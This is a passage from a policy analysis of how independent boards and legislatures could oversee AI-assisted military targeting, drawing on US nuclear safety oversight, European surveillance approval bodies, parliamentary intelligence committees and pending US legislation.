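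The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to examine mistakes that went back years. That is plausible, but lawmakers were already demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. A board with its own power to publish could at least have released the established facts while the rest of the inquiry continued.

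### Cuts to the staff who assess civilian harm

By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people to reduce and investigate civilian harm. About a tenth of that workforce remains, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict. Central Command's team fell from about ten people to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops methods and training, went from nearly 40 staff to seven.

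Before strikes, some civilian-harm specialists mapped where civilians lived and which buildings they used. Bloomberg reported that no such specialist had assessed the Minab site before the attack. A specialist might have noticed the playground, but the pace of the campaign makes this uncertain.

A review board would depend heavily on the assessors who investigate what happened after an operation. Drone footage can show that a missile destroyed a building, but it often cannot show who was inside. Assessors compare the military's strike records with reports from hospitals, journalists and relatives. Without this comparison, a mistaken strike may stay recorded as a success. The board would then see an error rate for the software that is too low, and might approve it for wider use.

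Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a Senate committee that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing them, and that only the report from Minab matched an American strike. Israel was also bombing Iran, so many of the strikes may not have been American. But a weekend is very little time to review nearly 40 cases, and Just Security writes that his answer contradicts civil society reporting and the department's own procedures.

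The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was breaking its own policy and federal law on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying, partly because its civilian protection center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the center to carry out specific tasks. Congress had barred the department from abolishing the center without new legislation, but had not stopped it from leaving the center with too few people to do its work.

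Funding is also short. In 2024 the department estimated that its civilian-harm plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and the 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding. A review board should therefore employ some assessors of its own, who could at least check a sample of strikes. It should also treat a lack of recorded errors as weak evidence that none occurred whenever few people were looking for them.

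### Witnesses who fear punishment

A log can show that an operator dismissed an alert after four seconds, but not why. The same alert might have appeared 300 times that day, or a superior might have told the team to ignore it. Only the people involved know, and they have little reason to tell investigators if their answers could end their careers or send them to prison.

Aviation separates safety investigations from inquiries into blame. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The US Air Force often runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force cannot use what they tell the board to discipline them. A second board collects evidence that the Air Force can publish and use in legal proceedings. Both boards receive the physical evidence and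 flight data, but the second has to interview witnesses again.

Inquiries meant to assign blame need different rules. A suspect must be able to stay silent and have a lawyer, and the evidence must meet the standards of a court. These inquiries can also hold a person responsible, which a safety inquiry cannot do. A confidential report on improving a screen's design would hardly be enough for families in Minab or Hawija. States also have a legal duty to investigate and prosecute serious war crimes, so a board could not offer witnesses a general amnesty.

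Compelling a person to testify to an inquiry can undermine a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity to make him testify about secret arms sales to Iran. He was later convicted of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at the trial.

A weapons statute should therefore assign the board's investigation and any criminal inquiry to different people. The board would investigate how the system and its users had failed, and nobody could use a witness's statement to the board against that witness, except to prosecute the witness for lying. Military police or prosecutors would conduct any criminal inquiry with their own interviews. Logs, images and messages would go to both the board and the criminal investigators, so that nobody could keep a document from the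 investigators by handing it to the board. If those records suggested a crime, the board would have to alert the prosecutors.

The HALO Act would let staff report concerns about AI confidentially, but the protection would not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The exception may be meant to stop wrongdoers from protecting themselves by filing a complaint. But an operator could also take it as a warning that reports of serious misconduct would not be confidential, and decide not to make one.

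## Powers to advise, approve or stop

A review board that finds a dangerous fault in a weapon might only be able to warn the defence ministry, or it might be able to keep the weapon out of service. Both kinds of power already exist in related fields, though the bodies that hold them do not review AI weapons. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can require a cabinet member to respond to its recommendations, while bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany can block surveillance the government wants to carry out.

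### Five levels of power

Suppose a board's tests show that a loitering munition often mistakes fuel tankers for missile launchers in snow. The table lists the powers the board might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the board can do | What the ministry can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Send a warning | Ignore it |
| Respond-or-explain | Recommend a ban on use in snow | Refuse, with written reasons and by a deadline |
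| Certificate needed for funding | Withhold the certificate, which stops purchases | Use the munitions it already owns |
| Binding approval | Refuse to approve use in snow | Improve the munition and apply again |
| Suspension after an incident | Order units to stop using it in snow | Fix the fault, or appeal if the law allows it |

A board that can only advise is effective when the ministry is willing to listen. Engineers may speak more openly to a board that cannot stop their project, and the board can send a warning within hours, but a minister in a hurry can leave it unread. Under a respond-or-explain power, the minister must accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. The minister still decides, but can no longer claim not to have known about a risk the board raised.

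Congress already ties some defence money to certificates. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a major weapons programme whose costs rise too far must end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is essential and meets several other conditions. In 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile after its estimated cost had risen by 81 percent. The department was judging its own programme, and an outside board would probably be harder to convince. This power suits AI poorly because retraining a model costs little. A supplier could replace a munition's classifier every month without using any of the money that the certificate controls.

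If the board's approval is binding, a munition cannot enter service until the board is satisfied, so the ministry has a reason to supply missing test results quickly.

A board with the power to suspend a weapon could respond to faults that appear only in use. Armed forces sometimes suspend their own equipment. The US military grounded its Ospreys for about three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people. An outside body would find it harder to give such an order during a war, when troops might depend on the weapon. It could reduce the effect on them by suspending only one use, such as attacks in snow. A board could also have this power without the power to approve weapons in advance. New weapons would then reach troops faster, but the board might have to wait for a disaster before it could act.

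### How the nuclear safety board gets an answer

The US Energy Department makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads and also regulates safety at the plants involved. Accidents at civilian reactors and revelations about the weapons plants damaged trust in that arrangement, and in 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at these roughly 100 facilities, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

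The president appoints its five members under much the same rules as PCLOB's, but they must be respected experts in nuclear safety. In June 2025 the board had about 110 staff, around 65 percent in technical posts. Some staff work permanently at five of the department's ten sites, where they watch dangerous operations and write weekly reports. Having staff on site helps the board find practical problems. In its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, the board found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material crashed off a steep cliff.

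The U.S. Code lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence, and set reporting requirements that bind the energy secretary. It also requires the board to review the design of a new facility before construction begins, but does not let the board delay construction.

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it set out what the secretary must do:

1. The board sends a draft recommendation, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
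2. The board sends the final version and publishes it.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board reaffirms or revises its recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to six congressional committees.
5. For whatever the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

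If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, the president makes the decision instead. The duty to publish does not apply to classified information.

This procedure makes it hard for a secretary to quietly ignore a warning, because any refusal must include reasons that Congress can read. It is also slow. Even if the secretary accepts everything and nobody asks for extra time, the deadlines allow 165 days before the department must produce a plan. A company that updated a targeting model every two weeks would have released 11 new versions by then.

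### What the department did with the recommendations

For about three decades the department did not reject a single recommendation. The first rejection came in 2019, according to *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites* (2019), a statement by the campaign group SRS Watch. The board feared that an accident at the Savannah River Site could expose people to tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who then ran the department's nuclear weapons agency, gave the final refusal, writing that the existing work was adequate and that more would be "unnecessarily duplicative". Congress received the explanation, but ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03* pointed out that Congress could not make the department accept the recommendation without passing a law or using the budget.

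The long run of acceptances is encouraging, though the board may have softened some recommendations to get them accepted. Acceptance also does not guarantee action. The secretary accepted a recommendation on nuclear safety requirements in 2021, and five years later the department had still not given the board parts of the required plan.

After the tritium refusal, the board instead used its power to demand reports, and in 2023 it required yearly updates on safety at the site. The department missed the update due on 4 April 2026. These requirements are binding under the law, but there is no penalty for a secretary who ignores them.

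### The fight over access, twice

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which required its staff and contractors to get senior leaders' approval before communicating with the board. The order also treated access as the department's decision. Congress responded in the defence act it passed in December 2019, replacing the board's right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considered necessary for its work. The secretary could refuse information only to a person who lacked a clearance or did not need the information for their duties. The department and the board would both have to report refusals to Congress twice a year. The amendment also confirmed that the board could see drafts and internal deliberations, as long as it did not publish them.

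The department rewrote its order, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to work together. This arrangement lasted until about the end of 2025. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials told the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety standards or deliberative material, and to hold back any request that might exceed its authority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) answered in April that Congress had already rejected the same arguments.

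In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit refusals of access in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It had been unable to finish reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous. The Department of Energy had paused its help while it considered whether the testers fell within the board's remit. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported that the board still could not see everything it wanted at the Nevada site.

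The department reasonably points out that some buildings on these sites have nothing to do with defence nuclear work. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions, but its next sentence gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The March memo omits that sentence. Officials then blacked out parts of reports before the board could judge whether they were relevant. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026), one of the memo's signatories, told an audience in April that the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year. That total is weak evidence of adequate access if the department chooses which documents to provide.

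A law for AI weapons could avoid some of this by letting the board see disputed material while a court decides whether the material falls within its remit. The example also suggests that reports to Congress are not enough to deter a determined department, since this one kept refusing requests even though it knew the board would report the refusals.

### A board with one member

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when its chair left. The American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reported that another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The Government Accountability Office writes that after a year without one, the board can offer little more than non-binding advice.

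The staff still inspect the sites, but some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer them. The board replies that the duty to cooperate does not depend on the number of board members. In July 2026 the board stopped publishing many of its routine safety reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). In summarizing a November briefing, the host still blamed the White House for not nominating enough members (Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026)). A president can therefore reduce a respond-or-explain power to plain advice without changing the law.

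### Britain's double lock

British intelligence agencies need two approvals for their most intrusive surveillance. A minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who holds or has held high judicial office, then reviews that decision, and the warrant normally has no effect until the commissioner approves it. Officials call this the "double lock".

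The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires commissioners to review the minister's decision on the principles that courts use in judicial review, so they mainly consider whether it was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the case afresh. A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to look at the case again.

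In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can also order the agency to destroy what it has collected.

Commissioners have refused well under 1 percent of applications, according to their office's annual reports. Agencies that expect a judge to read their applications probably drop or repair the weak ones first, and the refusal rate does not count those, so a low rate does not prove that commissioners approve applications without scrutiny. The office also inspects how agencies use their powers. It carried out 365 inspections in 2022, 44 of them at the intelligence services, according to the UK government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendments) Bill*.

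Scott (2019), in *Hybrid institutions in the national security constitution*, argues that the 2016 reforms, which combined approval and inspection in one office, risk undermining the features that had made the commissioners so useful for accountability. One danger is that, if a warrant turns out badly, the office has to investigate an operation that one of its own judges approved.

A law Parliament passed in 2024 allows deputies to stand in for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and allows the Commissioner to appoint temporary commissioners if there is a shortage. It also created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, had supported the idea on condition that a Judicial Commissioner approve each dataset or class of dataset. Once a Judicial Commissioner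 has approved a class, an agency can add similar datasets without waiting for judicial approval of each one.

### The Dutch and German approval bodies

The Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission, or TIB, began work in 2018. When a minister allows one of the intelligence services to hack a computer or intercept communications, TIB checks whether the permission is lawful. If TIB finds it unlawful, the permission lapses. Two of its three members have long experience as judges, and the third has been a technical expert, who can ask questions a judge might miss, such as whether breaking into an innocent company's server could crash it.

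TIB has refused a few percent of requests, several times the British rate. The two rates cover different kinds of request, judged under different legal tests, so they do not prove that TIB is stricter. In urgent cases the service can start with the minister's permission alone, and TIB reviews the case afterwards.

The services complained that the system was too rigid for tracking hackers who keep moving between servers. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2021 that the new law had hampered the services' operations, partly because the government had not prepared them properly. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 loosened the rules for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. In some cases, a service can now follow a target to a new server under an existing permission. In exchange, CTIVD, the committee that inspects the services, can order them to stop an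 operation in progress. The government can appeal against decisions by either body to the country's highest administrative court.

TIB's technical member, the software developer Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over the plan because it moved the assessment of technical risks away from TIB. His objection was serious, since a check during an operation may come too late to prevent a server from crashing. But by checking during the operation, CTIVD can see risks that nobody could have predicted from the original request.

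Germany created its Independent Control Council after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, needed much stronger supervision. Since January 2022 the council has checked the BND's orders for large-scale foreign surveillance before the service carries them out. Its six deciding members come from the senior federal courts and serve 12-year terms. A separate arm, with legal and technical staff, inspects the BND's work. In urgent cases one member can approve an order provisionally, but the others must then confirm it. The council's refusal rate does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how often it has changed the BND's plans.

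### Would approval work for weapons?

Strikes happen too quickly in wartime for a board to approve each one. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. If a board spent ten minutes on each target, it would need 21 reviewers each working an eight-hour shift, and they would know less about the targets than the officers who chose them. Even for British surveillance warrants, the judge approves a period of activity, usually six months, and does not examine each intercepted call. A board can instead approve the software before a war, though it still has to deal with updates.

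In the United States, binding powers also raise a constitutional problem. The president is commander in chief, while Congress funds the armed forces and makes rules for them. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress may not pass legislation that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law on which weapons the forces may field looks like an ordinary military rule, but a law requiring an outside body's permission for a particular attack would look much more like running a campaign. Suspending a weapon during a war falls between these cases. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss board members who refused approval, so the board's decisions would bind the Pentagon more firmly than the president.

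European countries have more freedom to give a review board binding powers. Britain's Parliament can limit ministers' power over the armed forces by statute, and TIB already rules on requests from the Dutch military intelligence service. But Britain applies a looser check to its forces' surveillance and use of informants overseas. The 2024 law gave a statutory basis to the commissioner's inspections of how the Ministry of Defence follows its own policies on these activities, but the ministry does not need a judge's approval each time.

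A board's approval can make it less clear who is responsible. If an approved munition destroyed a bus, the minister could cite the board's approval, and the board could reply that the commander had used the munition in the wrong place. The British system reduces this problem by requiring the minister to decide before the judge reviews the decision. For weapons, senior officials could first sign their own approval, as they do under Directive 3000.09. The board would then certify only specific findings, such as the false-alarm rate in the desert, and the commander would remain responsible for each attack.

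A board should not copy the British standard of review. A minister could reasonably approve a weapon on the evidence in the file even if that evidence was wrong, so the board's engineers need to test the weapon themselves.

A rival without a review board could field new software the day it is ready. This is a good argument against slow review, but a weaker one against review itself. If an enemy changed its camouflage every month and the board took 60 days to review each response, the response would always be out of date. However, a force also loses by fielding software that fires at its own aircraft or stops working under jamming. How much a rival gains by skipping review depends on how often its weapons fail, which armed forces rarely publish.

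### Updates every two weeks, review every 60 days

Suppose the munition's developer releases an update every two weeks, or 26 a year, and a full review takes 60 days. A single review team would finish about six reviews a year. If it always reviewed the newest version, troops would be using software two to four months old. With five teams the board could review every update, but each would still arrive 60 days late, including those that fixed dangerous faults.

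Reformers could propose an approved range of changes, risk classes or provisions for emergency use. The table applies each option to the same 26 updates, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Rule | What happens to the updates | Review time in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | All 26 wait 60 days | 1,560 days |
| Approved range | 22 wait one day for automatic tests, 4 wait 60 days | 262 days |
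| Risk classes | 16 go straight into use, 8 wait 10 days, 2 wait 60 days | 200 days |
| Emergency use | Urgent updates go straight into use, and the board reviews them afterwards | 1,560 days |

Under an approved range, the board decides in advance which changes the developer may make. Retraining on new pictures of the same launchers might fall inside the range, while adding a new type of target would trigger a re-review. The approach resembles Britain's approval of whole classes of datasets. The board would run the overnight test on stored pictures for each update. Anderson suggested that overseers might need AI to keep up with the agencies, and automatic testing is an obvious use for it.

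To decide whether an update is within the permitted range, the board should compare it with the version it originally approved. If each update were instead allowed to raise the false-alarm rate by 2 percent over the previous version, 22 updates could all pass and together raise the rate by about 55 percent (1.02^22 ≈ 1.55). Developers would also have more work. While an update that added a new target type waited for approval, they would need to keep producing versions without it for the troops.

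Risk classes save the most time in this example, but only if someone classifies the updates honestly. A ministry that wanted a quick answer would be tempted to label a retrained classifier as a minor fix. The board could check a random sample of the low-risk updates and, if it found a false label, move all of that developer's updates into a higher class. Saving time also depends on keeping the reviews in the middle class short. If those eight reviews took 40 days each instead of 10, the year's reviews would need 440 days, more than a single team has.

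Rules for emergency use are the hardest part of surveillance oversight to apply to weapons. A British judge who rejects an urgent warrant can have the collected data destroyed, but no later decision can undo a strike. Suppose a hurried update raises the false-alarm rate of a munition's target classifier from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and the force sends out ten of these munitions a day to strike without operator approval. If each munition encounters 50 vehicles that are not targets, the classifier will raise an average of 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 150 over a 60-day review. A quick check that caught the fault within three days would limit the total to seven or eight.

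The exception could also become permanent. Four more updates would arrive during the 60 days, and if each had its own emergency permission, the developer would replace every version before the board had finished reviewing it. The law could prevent this by attaching the permission to the munition instead of the version. The 60 days would then run from the first emergency update, regardless of any later ones. When they ended, the force would have to return to the last version the board had approved.

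## How legislatures supervise classified operations

A review board might find that a targeting program often relies on outdated files, but the program, the files and the error rate may all be secret. The board can tell the defence minister, who may do nothing. Legislators could cut the program's budget or change the law, but most of them have no right to see the finding.

In his study of British oversight, Scott explains that parliaments struggle to obtain secret material and to guarantee that members will not disclose it. Whether parliaments have members with relevant experience is also largely a matter of chance. Scott cites figures that list only 13 members elected to the House of Commons in 2015 as having a background in the armed services.

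### Who learns what, and when

| Channel | Who learns what | When | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and budget | The whole legislature learns who will sit on the board and what it costs | Before members take office, then yearly | Reject a nominee, or change the funding of the board or a weapon |
| Public report with a classified annex | Everyone reads the main findings, and a cleared committee also reads the secret details | Usually once a year | Press the minister in public, or question officials in private |
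| Notice to a cleared committee | A few members learn of a weapon or an operation | Shortly before or after its use | Ask for a briefing or propose a new law |
| Expert body elected by parliament | The experts see the files, and parliament gets an unclassified report | Throughout the year | Order a further inquiry or change the law |
| Vote to approve a system | A cleared committee reads the secret case for it, and other members may see only an outline | Before fielding | Approve or refuse |

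A ministry can use a classified annex to keep an embarrassing figure out of the public part of a report. Committee members who read both parts would notice but could not say so publicly. A statute could prevent some of this by requiring the public part to include totals that would be of little use to an enemy, such as how many systems the board reviewed, how many it rejected and how many strikes it was investigating.

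### Norway's elected committee

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, which inspects the country's intelligence and security services under a 1995 act. Members cannot sit in the Storting or have worked in the services, and they can serve for at most eight years. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), five members have political backgrounds, in different parties, and the other two bring legal and technological expertise. Two of the five, Grete Faremo and Kristin Krohn Devold, are former defence ministers, so they know how a ministry works but may also sympathise with it.

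The administration of the Storting, Norway's parliament, gives the oversight committee's members their security clearances, so the government cannot silence a critic by withdrawing a clearance. The committee can search the services' systems directly without telling them what it is looking for. A service must comply with a demand for access even if its head objects, and the objection goes into the annual report.

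In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections, opened 26 cases on its own initiative and spent about 52 million kroner (roughly $5 million). That November it told the Storting that the foreign intelligence service had unlawfully stored email subject lines in bulk. The law allowed the service to store metadata in bulk, such as who had written to whom, but a subject line is part of a message's content. Finding this kind of violation requires someone who can inspect a database and understand its contents.

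A legislature could not use the Norwegian law for a weapons board without changing it. The Norwegian committee does not judge how effective the services are, but a weapons board would have to judge how well a weapon works. The committee's remit also generally excludes activities that concern people living outside Norway, who would make up most of the people a weapon might hit abroad. The committee cannot demand ministries' internal documents. In 1999 the Storting decided to keep the intelligence service's most sensitive information from the committee, including information about some operations abroad, and upheld that limit in 2017.

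The act also lets a ministry suspend oversight in a crisis or war until the Storting decides otherwise. A weapons board would be needed most at such times. If its statute had such a clause at all, the suspension should end after a few days unless parliament voted to extend it.

The EOS Committee's reports to the Storting must be unclassified, and the services decide which passages are secret. According to its *Annual reports* page, the committee can partly remedy this by telling the Storting that it ought to look at the classified information in a particular case. Members of parliament then at least know that the public version omits something important.

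### Britain's committee and the Syria strike

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House votes on its own members. Serving ministers cannot join, and the committee elects its own chair. It can normally examine an operation only if it is over and the prime minister agrees that it is of significant national interest. The committee's reports go first to the prime minister, who can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work.

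In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated, and its April 2017 report, *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria*, accepted that Khan had posed a very serious threat. But the government refused to give the committee key papers that ministers had used in authorising the strike. The committee could therefore assess the intelligence about Khan but not how ministers had weighed it.

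The refusal reflected the committee's remit, which covers the intelligence agencies and only part of the defence ministry's work. The same limit could affect an inquiry into an AI weapon. Members might see the intelligence behind a target but have no right to see the weapon's confidence threshold or test results.

A prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he did not clear it for publication before the general election in December. The committee then had no members until July 2020, when it published the report. Johnson wanted the former minister Chris Grayling to be chair that month, but the committee's members elect their own chair, and another Conservative, Julian Lewis, won with opposition votes. The party responded by expelling Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months.

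### Germany's control panel

The members of Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel sit in the national parliament, the Bundestag. Each must be elected by a majority of all Bundestag members, so a party cannot appoint its own representative. In June 2025 the Left party's candidate and both candidates of the far-right AfD did not get enough votes. This rule lets the larger parties keep out people they do not trust with secrets, but it can also keep out the government's harshest critics.

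The German government must tell the Bundestag's oversight panel about the intelligence services' general activities and any particularly important events. The panel can demand files, question staff and visit the services' offices. The government may refuse, for instance to protect a source, but must give the panel its reasons. Panel members cannot share what they learn, even with the rest of the Bundestag, and can comment publicly on a case only if two-thirds of those present agree.

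The panel used that power in 2016 to criticise the foreign intelligence service for spying on allied governments. The same year, parliament created the post of permanent commissioner, with a staff to investigate on the panel's behalf. The panel's members were busy politicians who had struggled to do this work themselves and had often learned of scandals from the press.

Questions about weapons would usually go to the Bundestag's defence committee. It can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and the constitution requires it to do so if a quarter of its members ask. It held such an inquiry into an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two fuel tankers, and it killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. The one-quarter rule lets the opposition start an investigation the government would rather avoid, although the governing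 majority can still write the conclusions.

### Australia's new defence committee

Australia now has a parliamentary defence committee with access to classified information. The bill to create it passed on 4 March 2026 and became law on 13 March (Parliament of Australia, *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025*, 2025). The committee first met on 12 May and elected a government senator, Deborah O'Neill, as chair (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence, 2026).

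The remit of the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence would suit AI weapons well. Its *Role of the Committee* lists the development and purchase of military equipment, as well as wars, including those still under way. But a separate intelligence committee still oversees the defence department's three intelligence agencies. Targeting software draws on intelligence, so an inquiry into a mistaken strike might need both committees.

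Ministers keep considerable control. According to the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025*, the bill as introduced gave the government the chair and a majority on the committee. The committee could summon the head of a defence agency, but could not require anyone to disclose protected information unless a minister authorised it. It also needed a minister's permission to publish such information. A member who improperly disclosed committee information could go to prison for five years.

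An almost identical bill failed in the Senate in 2024 because the parties could not agree on who should sit on the committee. The dispute continued after the 2026 law passed. The Australian Greens' *Labor and Liberals create a secret AUKUS committee* (2026) argues that the prime minister has an effective veto over members and that smaller parties will be shut out. The bill reserved no seats for them. Other critics, quoted on Senator James Paterson's website, expect that closed hearings will not improve transparency. Officials may speak more frankly in private, but if ministers control both what members learn and what they publish, the public may never notice a difference. The committee is too new for its record to settle the question.

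In November 2025, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (2025) described another Australian reform, a bill that would let the committee alert the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, to concerns that might justify reviewing a particular operation. The Lawyer Mag's *Parliament passes national intelligence oversight bill* reports that the bill has passed. A security-cleared committee could similarly raise concerns with a weapons board, where engineers would read the logs.

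### Notice within 48 hours

In the United States, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation". The U.S. Code defines this as one of three things:

- a lethal or capture operation that targets specific individuals
- an operation in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners
- an operation to free someone from hostile forces

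The duty Congress created in 2013 at first applied only outside the United States and outside areas of major hostilities. Later amendments widened it, and in 2021 Congress removed an exemption for Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq.

The committees therefore learn quickly about a drone strike on a named militant. They may not receive a notice about an attack on a missile launcher that Maven proposed as a target, unless the department treats the attack as self-defence. The law does not require notices to mention AI, but Congress could easily require them to include the name and version of any software that proposed the target. Notices do little to prevent harm because they arrive after the operation, but committees can use them to decide which records to request.

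The rules on cyber weapons are closer to what a review board would need. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must send the defense committees the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter and report any use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. The quarterly report would also suit AI weapons, particularly if it listed each system. The 48-hour notices would be impractical because a committee could not read one for every strike in a campaign as large as the one against Iran. A weekly summary, with separate notices for strikes that reportedly harmed civilians, would be more useful.

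For the CIA's covert actions, the president can limit notice to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a later explanation, according to PolitiFact. This rule does not generally cover military operations, though presidents sometimes brief the same eight people about them. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed them before the 2026 strikes on Iran, but not before the operation in Venezuela. Such a briefing can warn congressional leaders that a war is coming, but it is unlikely to cover how a model chose its targets.

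### What the Pentagon must already report on autonomous weapons

The defence acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, and waivers of the senior review. These duties follow the directive's categories, so if the Pentagon decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, it has no approval or waiver to report. The same is true of decision-support software, so a committee could receive every required report without learning anything about the Pentagon's most widely used targeting program.

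Long waivers are another weakness. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the annual report might not include waivers from earlier years, and they recommend regular updates on any waiver without an end date. They also suggest that any detailed rules Congress writes into law for autonomous weapons should expire after a year or two, so that legislators have to reconsider them.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee to report on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, but does not require the department to announce that the committee exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had met. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to ask for a staff briefing on the department's plans. Such letters are often the only way to find out whether officials are working on a required report.

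### Notice under Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, now before the U.S. Senate, would give Congress earlier warning. The defense secretary would have to notify both armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the system's mission, safeguards and limitations, summarise its tests, and identify the people accountable for it.

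Two weeks is long enough to hold a closed briefing and send a critical letter, but not normally to pass a new law. The committees could not stop the deployment themselves. They would also receive only a summary of the tests, which might leave out the false-alarm rate. An independent board's report would give them something to compare with that summary.

The word "category" could make the duty much weaker than it looks. One of the bill's categories is AI that supports lethal targeting, which the armed forces already use. The department could argue that this category's first deployment has already happened, so no new targeting program needs a notice. The clause would be stronger if it covered each system and each major change to it.

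In "extraordinary circumstances", the secretary could send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, but at the pace of the Iran war, a new program could help choose hundreds of targets before any committee knew about it.

The bill exempts some types of weapon, such as supervised missile defences, from its ban on autonomous weapons. A separate rule would require the secretary to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before fielding an exempt weapon, that it met the bill's conditions. This rule has no emergency exception. The certificate would go to the appropriations committees as well as the armed services committees, so the members who control the money would see it. It would also list substantial changes since any earlier certificate, but the bill does not clearly require a new certificate each time the software changes.

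### A vote on each weapon

Section 8 of Gillibrand's bill would let Congress approve an autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions. The procedure has six steps:

1. The secretary sends the armed services committees a request with a classified annex. The annex explains why the mission needs the weapon, how the Pentagon would limit its use and risks, and what role human judgment would play. It also includes a legal opinion.
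2. A member introduces a joint resolution of approval within 30 days.
3. Each armed services committee has 20 days to deal with the resolution. After that, it goes to the full chamber's calendar anyway.
4. Once it is on the Senate's calendar, senators can move to take it up without debating that motion. They then have at most 10 hours of debate and cannot amend it.
5. If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the weapon may enter service.
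6. The approval lapses after three years. To renew it, the secretary must certify that the weapon stayed within its approved limits, and Congress must vote again.

The limit on debate prevents a minority of senators from blocking the vote with a filibuster. The bill provides no matching right to force a vote in the House, where the majority's leaders could leave the resolution on the calendar.

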